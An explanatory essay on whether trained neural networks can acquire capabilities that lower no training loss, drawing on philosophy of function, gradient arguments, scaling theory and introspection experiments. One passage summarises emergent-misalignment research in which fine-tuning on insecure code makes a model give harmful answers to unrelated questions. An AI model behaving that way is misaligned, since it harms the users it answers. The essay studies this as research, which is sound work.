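# Whether trained AI systems can acquire capabilities that serve no function

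## What it means for a capability to serve no function

Some large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, can sometimes report that a researcher has altered the numbers inside them while they were running. Nobody altered the numbers this way during training, so training cannot have rewarded the models for noticing it.

The case is part of the general question of whether training can leave a system with an ability that contributes nothing to what the training was for. Engineers train a modern AI system by choosing a measure of error and letting an automatic procedure adjust the system until the error is small, so it is natural to expect that every ability in the finished system is there because it reduced the error. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reasons this way about his experiments on Claude at Anthropic, the company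 that makes it. Because training never exposed the models to the alterations he made, he writes, the mechanism that detects them "must have developed for some other functional purpose". This plausible inference assumes that every mechanism in a trained network developed for some purpose, which is the point in dispute.

### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. The first layer takes numbers that represent the input, multiplies and adds them, and passes the results to the next layer, and so on to the output. These intermediate results are called activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations differ with every input. Concept injection, the technique used in the opening example, changes the activations but not the parameters. A language model takes text split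 into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next.

The parameters start out as random numbers. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergent abilities that people design only the simple structure of the network and the training algorithm, and discover afterwards what the result can do. The algorithm needs a number to lower, and that number is the loss. For next-token prediction over N tokens it is

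L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together and p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of Italy is Rome". If the network gives "Rome" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the sum; at a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.69.

A gradient step lowers the loss a little. The algorithm computes how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly, then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of those rates and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over many batches of text. Each step responds only to the loss on the examples in its batch, and it changes abilities only by changing parameters. Since one parameter usually contributes to many abilities, a step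 that improves one ability can also change others.

*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) describes the usual stages of training. Pre-training on an enormous body of text gives the network most of its knowledge and skill, but the resulting model does not reliably follow instructions, and it can produce abuse and falsehoods because its training text contains both. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example instructions with good answers, using the same next-token loss. They then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network learns to predict which outputs people prefer and the model is trained to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. The loss at this stage is the negative of that score. "The loss" therefore refers to different quantities at different stages, and an ability can help lower the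 loss at one stage without helping to lower it at the next.

### Four meanings of "function"

Asking what an ability is for can mean asking whether it lowers the loss, whether the developers intended it, whether users find it useful, or what part it plays in the network's computation. The answers often differ. For example, the ability to write a convincing abusive forum post lowers the pre-training loss because the training text includes such posts, though no developer wanted the model to have it. Developers' intentions affect the parameters only through their choice of data, architecture and loss.

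Usefulness is even further from function. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that use gives a thing a new function only when it shapes the thing's later development. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the maker added colours and moulds and refined it for play. WD-40 displaces water from machine parts, and although many people use it as a lubricant, its makers seem never to have adjusted the basic formula for that use. They think language models resemble Play-Doh because post-training optimises them to answer questions and give advice. The criterion works equally well for single abilities. If users discover that a model writes good limericks, their enjoyment does not affect the training loss. The ability begins to matter to training only if the company collects ratings of limericks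 and trains on them.

Philosophers of biology have argued over a similar ambiguity for half a century. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, credits a 1973 article by Larry Wright with reorienting their debate. Wright, and later Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, defined function by history, an approach that Amundson and Lauder, in *Function without Purpose*, call the selected-effect account. For Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. A heart both pumps and thuds, but its function is to pump because hearts spread by pumping. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, accepts the strange consequence that if molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would circulate blood but have no proper function, since it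 would have no history. By the same reasoning, nobody could identify a network's selected-effect functions from its parameters alone, because an identical set of parameters produced by chance would compute the same things without having any such functions.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the assumption that a thing's function must explain why it is there. He imagines a stone that fell by chance onto a mosaic in a ruined building, where local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. The stone tells the time, but that is not why it is there. On his account, which philosophers call causal-role function, a part has a function relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do. For example, the heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the body moves food, oxygen and waste around. Millikan replies that this account captures what a thing functions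 *as* but leaves out purpose. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose.

Both notions apply to networks, but causal-role function is too broad to help with the opening puzzle. Any component that helps a model report an altered activation has a causal role in the report by definition, so no capability would rest on parts without a function. The puzzle concerns the training loss. A training function is the contribution that a capability makes to lowering the loss during training, and a capability that makes no such contribution is functionless, however useful or remarkable it is. Training function resembles the selected effect, with lower loss in place of reproductive success. But in the standard formulation that Buller gives in an essay on selected-effect theories, a trait keeps its function if selection favoured it for that effect "at some point in evolutionary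 history", whereas a capability loses its training function when it stops lowering the loss.

### The removal test

A capability has a training function if removing it, and nothing else, would raise the training loss. Let θ be the trained parameters, and let θ′ be the parameters of a network that behaves identically except that it lacks capability C. Then C has a training function if L(θ′) > L(θ), where L is the loss on the training data for the stage in question.

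A toy case shows how the test works and why it is hard to carry out. Suppose engineers train a small network to add pairs of whole numbers below 100, but leave out every pair of equal numbers. The network learns to add, and it can also double, answering 74 when given 37 + 37. Now imagine a second network that gets every sum right except the doubles. Its training loss is the same, because training included no doubles. Doubling therefore has no training function in the first network, although adding does.

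The usual way to remove a capability from a network is ablation, which sets chosen activations to zero or to an average value. But capabilities tend to share circuits, so removing one can damage others. The circuit that adds 37 and 37 also adds 37 and 38, so disabling it to remove doubling ruins all the sums and raises the loss. An experimenter who saw only the higher loss would wrongly conclude that doubling serves a function. Nolfi gives a reason to expect much of this sharing in language models. A skill helps prediction only to the extent that it works with other skills, so skills that develop because they help prediction become integrated. For example, knowledge of facts is so closely tied to language ability that people can retrieve facts by asking in ordinary sentences. It may be impossible in practice to remove one and leave the other intact.

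Removal can also miss a function that is there. Cummins makes this point against Ernest Nagel, whose analysis of function required a part to be necessary for some process. A healthy person's blood stays clean after the left kidney is removed, even though that kidney had been cleaning it. The brain also has duplicate mechanisms. Similarly, if a network has two circuits for the same job, disabling one would not raise the loss. An experimenter therefore has to remove the capability everywhere the network carries it, and confirm with a behavioural test that it is gone, before drawing conclusions from the loss. Even then, the experimenter could easily mistake a small contribution for zero, since a capability that saves one unit of loss on one token in ten million lowers the average by only 0.0000001.

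Whether a capability serves a function also depends on how finely one describes it, and no experiment can settle which description to use. Doubling could be called a separate capability, or it could be called addition, which has a training function, applied to new numbers. Both descriptions fit the network. The opening puzzle has the same ambiguity. "Reporting a concept that a researcher has injected" cannot have lowered the loss on any training text, but "noticing that one's activations do not fit the context" perhaps could have, and Lindsey suggests an anomaly detector of roughly this sort as one possible mechanism. Anyone who claims that a capability is functionless therefore has to specify the capability and the test. The claim is more interesting the more the test differs from training. Doubling is a dull case because 37 + 37 looks so much like 37 + 38, while detecting injected concepts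 is striking to the extent that injection produces activations unlike those that ordinary text produces.

### Rewarded, instrumental, byproduct and leftover capabilities

A rewarded capability is one that the loss measures directly. Completing "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome" is an example, since the training text contains that sentence or many like it.

An instrumental capability is one that nobody asked for but that lowers the loss by helping the model do something else. Nolfi's main example is tracking beliefs. A model can better predict what a character in a story will say next if it distinguishes what has happened from what the character knows. Nolfi cites a study in which GPT-4 solved 95% of 40 classic false-belief tasks. Similarly, a robotic hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube became good at turning and shifting objects in general. Tracking beliefs has a training function in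 the full sense, because a model that lost the skill would predict less well and have a higher loss. Nolfi's description of such skills as side effects can therefore mislead.

A byproduct capability comes with something that lowers the loss but does not lower it itself, as doubling came with adding. Biologists call comparable traits spandrels or exaptations. It is unsettled whether the detection of injected concepts is a byproduct. Lindsey thinks some of the abilities he found may be "piggybacking" on mechanisms that serve other purposes, which would make them byproducts under a narrow description.

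A leftover capability lowered the loss earlier in training but no longer does. For example, a model might learn from text in many languages during pre-training, after which its developers post-train it on English conversations alone. The ability to write Finnish would lower the loss in the first stage but not in the second, though the model might still be able to write Finnish at the end. Experimenters could not distinguish this ability from a byproduct with a removal test at the end of training, because removing either would leave the final loss unchanged. They would have to run the test on saved copies of the network from earlier stages, using the losses of those stages.

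### What counts as a capability

Researchers define "capability" in different ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two definitions. Under the first, a model has a capability over a domain of inputs if its outputs there approximate the correct mathematical function. Under the second, a model has a capability for addition if any circuit inside it can add, even if that circuit is never active, so a network could have any number of abilities that it never shows. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It also distinguishes competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. It is hard to say what trying means for a neural network, so a more practical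 definition is that a capability is something a system can do reliably on a stated test, with a stated amount of help such as prompting or a trained readout.

Whether a model counts as having a capability can depend on the help it is given. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a version of the open model Qwen with about 32 billion parameters. By default the model denied that anything had happened. But the logit lens, which turns the activations of intermediate layers into next-token predictions, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the researchers added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model therefore contained the information without the document but could barely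 report it, and adding the document made it fairly capable of doing so.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but leaves open whether the network uses it. Similarly, a doctor can recognise a faulty heart valve by its sound, although the sound plays no part in circulating blood.

A behaviour that appears once may be luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning improves reasoning, defines capability through the probability that a model solves a given task. A task counts as feasible when that probability is above zero by a fixed margin, which separates stable ability from "lucky guesses". The margin matters because researchers often sample many times, and a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.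 Lindsey's best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models claim an injection when there was none, particularly because the question encourages the model to say yes. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same phenomenon, the prompt tells the model that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and then asks whether it detects one.

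People often call surprising abilities in AI systems emergent, but the term does not indicate whether an ability lowers the loss. CSET distinguishes two senses of the word. In the older sense, from the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it is hard to predict from the system's parts, which is true of every ability of a neural network. In the newer sense, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as developers make models larger and train them on more data, though researchers dispute how many of these sudden jumps are real. Three-digit addition, one of the best-known examples of an apparent jump, helps a model predict any text that contains sums. Doubling in the toy network could improve smoothly as engineers enlarged the network, but it would serve no training function at any size.

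## The view that training builds only what lowers the loss

People who doubt that training produces functionless capabilities point out that each gradient step responds only to the loss. They accept that language models have many abilities nobody asked for, but they think these abilities help the models predict text or earn reward. They would not expect a model to have a complex ability that helped with neither.

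### The zero-gradient argument

Suppose that a change to a network's parameters would bring it closer to a new capability without affecting any output on the training data. The loss would then stay the same. If v is the direction of the change, L(θ + εv) = L(θ) for every small ε, so the slope of the loss along v, which is v·∇L(θ), is zero. The plain gradient descent update θ − η∇L(θ) therefore does not move the parameters along v, either towards the capability or away from it. Since this holds for every batch, the parameters' component along v keeps its random initial value.

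Chance can produce simple mechanisms, but it is much less likely to produce complex ones, because they need many parameters to have suitable values together. To report an altered activation, for example, one part of the network has to detect the alteration, others have to carry the signal forward, and others have to turn it into words. None of these parts produces a report without the rest. Even on the generous assumption that only 100 parameters matter and each has an even chance of starting with a suitable value, the chance that all of them do is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. These figures are invented, and the true odds are better because many different sets of parameters could do the same job in a real network. But the odds still shrink exponentially as the number of necessary parts grows.

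A complex mechanism is unlikely to arise by chance, even if it would be useful. But if a half-built version of a useful mechanism already lowers the loss a little, gradient descent favours it, and thousands of small steps can build the rest. Gradient descent does not favour a useless mechanism at any stage, so one should not expect to find a complex one in a trained network.

### The argument from frequency

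A capability that would lower the loss may still fail to appear if the reduction is too small. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and a skill that saves 2 nats on a token could, for example, raise the probability of the right token from 0.10 to 0.74. If that skill applies to only one token in ten million, it lowers the average loss by 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats. A skill that saves 0.1 nats on one token in a hundred lowers it by 10⁻³ nats, which is 5,000 times as much, so training pushes the network toward it far more strongly and steadily. With batches of a million tokens, about nine batches in ten would contain no example of the rare skill, and by the time the network had begun to learn it, more frequent skills might have taken up the available parameters.

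A skill's rarity is more a reason to expect that a model will learn it late than that it will never learn it. If the skill applied to one token in ten million, a training run of 300 billion tokens would still include about 30,000 on which it applied, and that might well be enough.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the competition between skills into a theory of why larger models do better. They wanted to reconcile the smooth fall of the average loss, as developers add parameters and data, with the sudden arrival of particular abilities. They conjecture that prediction breaks down into discrete units, called quanta, each of which is a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill that a network either has or lacks. A well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first. The frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law, so that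 the k-th quantum helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it, a network with the first n quanta has an expected loss of about

Lₙ ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α + 1))] · n^−α,

where ζ(α + 1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. The loss approaches its floor a smoothly, although each quantum arrives all at once. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network. Data can also be the bottleneck, because the network needs some minimum number of examples of a quantum before it can learn it.

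Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task designed to fit it. Each input was a string of bits, in which one of 500 control bits indicated which of 500 subtasks to perform. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100 others, contained an odd number of ones. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the overall loss fell smoothly because it averaged over so many jumps.

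Language models fit this account less neatly. Across six models of the openly available Pythia family, the average loss followed a power law, falling by about 6% with each doubling of the number of parameters, but the seventh and largest model did not fit the curve. The loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes rather than one, so Michaud and colleagues have to suppose that most tokens draw on several quanta. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

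Later work has kept the idea of discrete skills but questioned what determines their order. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how the loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training runs that repeat the same text, and argues that repetition creates no new rare skills because it adds no new examples of them.

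None of this rules out functionless capabilities. Michaud and colleagues define quanta as things that a model must learn to reduce the loss, so their definition excludes functionless capabilities whether or not networks have them. Their toy experiment does support the claim that frequency strongly affects which useful skills a network acquires. If prerequisites matter too, a skill's arrival depends partly on what else the network has learned, and not only on how much the skill reduces the loss.

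### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that the way to understand a language model is to ask what problem it was trained to solve, a method they take from cognitive science and biology. Clark's nutcracker, for example, hides thousands of seeds a year and does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on hidden seeds. Language models are trained to predict Internet text, so the researchers expected them to do better on tasks that appear often in that text than on equally simple tasks that seldom appear, and they tested trained models for this effect.

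McCoy and colleagues' clearest test uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because forum users hide spoilers with it. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. The other 22 shifts are rare. The researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the shift, showed them an example, and asked them to decode 100 ordinary sentences. GPT-4 decoded 82% correctly at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3, and at least 50% at a shift of 13, but less than 3% at every rare shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. Some of its wrong answers were fluent sentences. For example, when given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" at a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

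Other pairs of tasks gave GPT-4 similar trouble:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |

McCoy and colleagues also used number sorting as a control. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in Internet text as reverse alphabetical order, whereas writers mention ascending and descending numerical order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order was evidently not the difficulty.

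These results count against the assumption that byproducts arise automatically. Anyone who can shift letters back by one and by three can shift them back by two. A network with a general procedure for shifting would have been able to decode the rare ciphers as a byproduct, just as the toy network in the previous section acquired doubling. GPT-4 had no such procedure that it could use when asked directly.

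The accuracies are out of date, because they describe June 2023 versions that answered at once, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. McCoy and colleagues claimed that rare tasks were harder for the models, not that they were impossible, and they noted that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy substantially. If a capability is always relative to a stated amount of help, GPT-4 lacked the capability for rare ciphers when asked directly, but it may have had it for some of them with more help. Accuracy also doesn't follow frequency exactly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the corpus they counted, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from that corpus.

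### How far indirect pressure reaches

Counting examples works for ciphers because text illustrates them directly. It works less well for an ability such as tracking what a character believes, which helps with prediction only by helping the model understand the story. Nolfi holds that accurate prediction requires comprehension, which in turn requires skills of this kind. He adds that training is less likely to produce a skill the more indirectly that skill is linked to the rewarded task, which implies that a capability with no link to the task is the least likely to develop.

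Nolfi admits that the abilities of language models are surprising under this rule, and he suggests three conditions that helped them develop. First, prediction error is a very reliable measure of a model's knowledge and skill. Second, written language is easier to predict than a robot's physical surroundings, where small differences grow into large ones. Third, there is an enormous amount of text to train on. He overstates the first condition when he writes that every improvement in a system's skills lowers the error and every regression raises it. That would make functionless capabilities impossible, but the toy network could lose its ability to double without any change in its error.

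Nolfi also proposes a limit on the abilities a model can acquire by learning only to predict human text. Human abilities shaped human language, so they should be enough to understand it, and the model should not develop "alien" abilities that no human has, though it might surpass people at abilities they share. Detecting a vector that somebody has added to one's activations seems to be a clear example of an alien ability, although a defender of the limit could call it a version of noticing that a thought is out of place.

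The argument for the ceiling shows at most which abilities prediction *requires*. It rules out other abilities only if one already assumes that training builds nothing else. It also covers only learning from human text. Nolfi contrasts this with trial-and-error learning, as in AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and was not limited to human solutions. Developers now also train leading language models by trial and error, rewarding them for correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. The ceiling does not obviously apply to what the models learn this way.

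### Whether introspection helps in training

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* applies this reasoning to the puzzle of the altered activations. It examines whether access to a model's own internal states would help at any stage of training.

In pre-training, the model predicts text written by people or occasionally by other models, which requires a good model of human beings. People can predict each other partly by introspection because they share a cognitive architecture, but a network's internal processes probably differ from those of the text's author. Perhaps models learn to imitate people by becoming like them, including in their ability to introspect. According to the essay, this is too speculative to be the default assumption.

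Training on human preferences rewards a model for predicting what users like. In this training, some sense of its own uncertainty could help the model avoid making things up, but the essay argues that judging uncertainty doesn't require anything as robust as introspection.

Training by trial and error on mathematics and code is the stage most likely to produce introspection, since a model might solve more problems if it could tell that its approach was failing. But it can usually tell this by rereading what it has written, just as it can criticise a stranger's text. It also could not use introspection to learn general lessons about its habits, because it works on each problem separately and has no lasting memory. The essay also expresses doubt that this stage could create a robust ability that the model entirely lacked before.

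According to the essay, even if one kind of introspection were useful, a general ability would not follow. An early animal that benefited from telling day from night would have evolved some sensitivity to light, but this gives no reason to expect full colour vision. Similarly, imagine that engineers occasionally copy a model's activations from one token to the next and train the model to count the copies. The model would surely learn to count them. But information passes between tokens through attention heads, each of which extracts something fairly specific, and heads that had learned to detect copies would not automatically detect anything else. So even if a sense of uncertainty is useful in training, that does not explain why a model can name an injected concept.

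A model with access to its own states might also not report them. Almost every "I" in the training text refers to somebody other than the model, so there is no evident reason the model would use its own states to predict the next words of a character called the assistant.

The essay makes a good case that the usual accounts of why introspection is useful are too vague. But failing to think of a use is only modest evidence that there is none, particularly since, as Nolfi recalls, the abilities of language models surprised the people who built them. The essay also concedes, about Lindsey's proposed anomaly detector, that it would perhaps be more surprising if models could *not* recognise odd combinations of concepts in their own processing, since recognising them would help to direct what comes next. If that is right, part of the mechanism behind the reports has a function in training. It remains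 unexplained how a model gets from registering an oddity to representing it as a fact about itself and reporting it.

### Predictions and a weak step

The view makes testable predictions. A complex capability should appear only when the training data make it useful, even in an architecture that could support it. Rare skills should lag behind common ones of equal difficulty. When researchers find an elaborate capability with no apparent use, further work should reveal either a use or a simpler explanation of the behaviour. This last prediction could be unfalsifiable, because an ingenious defender can nearly always invent a use. The removal test guards against this, because removing a capability would not raise the loss if its supposed use were invented.

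The view's implications for leftover capabilities are less clear. A gradient of zero does not remove anything, so these capabilities could survive indefinitely unless something else gradually removed them, such as a rule that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step.

The zero-gradient argument shows only that an update has no component along v, the direction that changes the useless capability without changing the training outputs. Because capabilities share parameters, a step in another direction that improves a useful capability can also change the useless one. Training changed the toy network's answer to 37 + 37 from a random number to 74 by adjusting the parameters it shares with 37 + 38 and thousands of other sums.

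Michaud and colleagues used this kind of overlap to find out which tokens depend on the same skill. They grouped tokens whose losses would push the parameters in similar directions, because they reasoned that a shared mechanism produces similar gradients.

The calculation about chance has the same gap. It assumes that only direct pressure from the loss or chance could coordinate a hundred parameters, but training may have already coordinated most of them for a different task. Mechanisms vary a great deal in how much they can do beyond the task that shaped them. The toy network's adding circuit handles doubles perfectly, while whatever GPT-4 used to decode shifts of one and three barely helped with a shift of two.

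## The view that training also produces capabilities it never rewarded

People who expect byproducts start from a gap in the zero-gradient argument. A network uses the same parameters for many different inputs, so training also changes how it responds to inputs it never receives in training, and sometimes that change amounts to a new ability.

A model with only two parameters can acquire a capability that its training never rewarded. The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It is trained on two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both of which should give 1. To fit them, both weights must become 1. The model then outputs 2 for (1, 1) and 7 for (3, 4), so it can add, although no training example contained two nonzero numbers. A lookup table, which stores a separate output for every input, can fit the two examples just as well, but its entry for (1, 1) keeps its initial value.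 Since the table and the linear model have the same training loss, the linear model's ability to add has no training function under the removal test.

### Shared parameters

Let A be the training loss and B the loss on a test that training never uses. A gradient step on A changes the parameters by −η∇A. If the step is small, the change in B is roughly the slope of B times the change in the parameters:

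ΔB ≈ ∇B · (−η∇A) = −η ∇A·∇B.

The dot product ∇A·∇B multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. When it is positive, the step that lowers A also lowers B, even though B plays no part in training. When it is negative, the step raises B. If A and B depend on entirely different parameters, the dot product is zero and B doesn't change.

If the loss for the two-weight model is half the squared error, the loss on the sums 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 is A = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)², and the loss on 1 + 1 is B = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². When both weights start at zero, ∇A is (−1, −1) and ∇B is (−2, −2), so their dot product is 4. With η = 0.1, the formula gives a drop in B of 0.40. The step moves both weights to 0.1, which raises the model's answer to 1 + 1 from 0 to 0.2 and lowers B by 0.38, from 2 to 1.62. The formula is off by 0.02 because it uses the slope of B at the start of the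 step, and that slope changes as the weights move. In the lookup table, A depends only on the entries for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and B only on the entry for (1, 1), so the dot product is always zero.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made the same comparison in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on insecure code makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is a new disposition rather than a new capability, but the same calculation applies. Nadaf calculated how far the first fine-tuning step would shift the model's preference between a harmful and a harmless answer on each group of test prompts. The calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts Nadaf then measured over as many as 375 steps.

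The overlap was small but appeared with every kind of real text that Nadaf tried. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the first step scored about 0.02 for each kind, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. Ordinary harmless chat scored a little higher than insecure code. Nadaf concludes that the forecast mostly reflects how easily any fine-tuning changes the answers to each prompt. The study therefore supports the claim that training on one text spills over onto others, but it does much less to explain why a particular spillover is harmful.

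Gradients can also conflict. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that gradients from two fine-tuning datasets containing the same answers pointed in different and potentially opposing directions. However, the researchers centred the gradients on their mean before comparing them, which would tend to remove any component they shared.

The alignment can change during training, even for a single test. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied a close relative of the two-weight model. They trained networks to reproduce points from several clusters, each on its own axis, and tested them on the point that combined all the cluster centres. One-layer linear models moved steadily towards the right answer. Deeper models, especially when the data had few dimensions, first moved towards it, then turned towards the strongest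 training cluster, and finally came back. Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal in an image generator tested on combinations of size, colour and shape missing from its training data. The formula implies that ∇A·∇B was negative while the test loss was rising. An experimenter who tested the model only during that period could have concluded that training was destroying the byproduct.

### Many functions fit the same data

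Training can affect a network's output on an untested input through shared parameters, but the training data do not determine what that output will be. For example, the small model could have a third parameter, c, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c·x₁x₂. The product x₁x₂ is zero on both training examples, so the model can fit both perfectly with any value of c. Its output for (1, 1) is then 2 + c. The model adds if c = 0 and computes exclusive-or if c = −2, giving 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1 and 0 when both are. The training loss does not depend on c, so gradient descent leaves c at its initial value, and the model adds if that value is zero.

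The choice among functions that fit equally well is the work of the inductive bias, and small changes in architecture can alter it. All four of these models fit the two examples exactly:

| Model | Answer for (1, 1) after training |
|---|---|
| w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 2 |
| b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 1.33 |
| The larger of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ | 1 |
| Lookup table | Its starting value |

The second model differs from the first only by a constant, b. Both examples increase b, but only one increases each weight, so b grows twice as fast as either weight. Starting from zero, training ends with b at ⅔ and each weight at ⅓, so unlike the first model, this one cannot add. These values have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit the examples. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) lists known biases of gradient descent, including tendencies towards small parameters, sparse solutions and,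 in linear classifiers, wide margins between classes.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, described such a bias for functions of yes-or-no inputs. They found that training tends to favour functions whose terms multiply as few inputs together as possible. They proved this for several simple kinds of network and observed it in some Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In their example, a network learns to compute the majority of three votes, each +1 or −1, from elections in which the first two voters never both vote −1. The true rule is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has a term that multiplies three inputs. The rule ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) gives the same result in every election in the training data and never multiplies more than two. But when the first two voters both vote −1 and the third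 votes +1, this simpler rule outputs +1, although the majority voted −1. Abbe and colleagues note that the preference weakens at very large learning rates and in some other architectures.

The bias operates whether or not its result is useful. Suppose the two-weight model's examples had come from exclusive-or, so that the right answer for (1, 1) was 0. A model with zero weights outputs 0 for every input, so it starts out right about (1, 1) by accident. Training then changes the parameters exactly as before, moving the answer to 2 and raising the loss on that input from 0 to 2. Whether this counts as learning to add or failing at exclusive-or depends on what the experimenter wanted.

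### Readouts from activations built for something else

Training can also produce activations that make other tasks easy. After training, the two-weight model computes w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which now equal the two inputs, and adds them. If an experimenter attaches a second output that weights these activations by 1 and −1, the model can also subtract. Subtraction needs only these two extra numbers because the model already computes the activations for the sum. When w₁ and w₂ were both zero, no readout could have extracted anything from the activations.

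However, no weighted sum of the two activations computes exclusive-or, because one that gives 1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1) must give 2 for (1, 1). Even when a readout succeeds, an experimenter has to check that the trained activations make the task easier than the raw inputs or a random network's activations do. In this example, the raw inputs would have supported subtraction just as well, and random networks can also support many readouts.

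Language models already have a general way of turning activations into words, so a prompt may be enough to elicit a capability that training never rewarded. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 questions to respond with randomly chosen labels as its first or second word. They then asked questions that were not in the fine-tuning, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and the model had become better at giving the right label. This improvement is a byproduct of the fine-tuning, but possibly a minor one. The researchers allowed only the 50 labels as answers, and the model may simply have given the label it had learned to associate with the prompt, without representing anything about its own future behaviour.

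What else a network can do with a representation depends on how the representation is organised, which the network's outputs do not reveal. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary gradient descent. The evolved network broke the picture into orderly parts. In the network trained by gradient descent, the parts were redundant and tangled, so adjusting one feature tended to disturb others. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, and that they may, for instance, split the knowledge of how to add into disconnected pieces that each work only in certain contexts. If so, learning a skill in one context would produce fewer unrewarded capabilities elsewhere than the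 model's accuracy at that skill suggests. The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single image, so the extension to language models remains a conjecture.

### Researchers who expect byproducts in real models

Lindsey suspects that some abilities, including silent control of a thought, are byproducts of training. He told Claude to think about a word such as "aquariums" while writing an unrelated sentence. The model's activations represented the word more strongly than when he told it not to think about the word, and promising a reward for thinking about it had much the same effect. Lindsey suspects that the computations developed because people ask models to *talk* about particular topics, and that thinking about a topic "piggybacks on this existing mechanism". If he is right, the mechanism had a function in training, although silent control did not.

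This view is partly compatible with the one in the previous section. Someone can hold both that gradient descent builds complex mechanisms only when they lower the loss and that those mechanisms can also do things that do not lower it. The two views then differ mainly over how extensive these extra abilities are.

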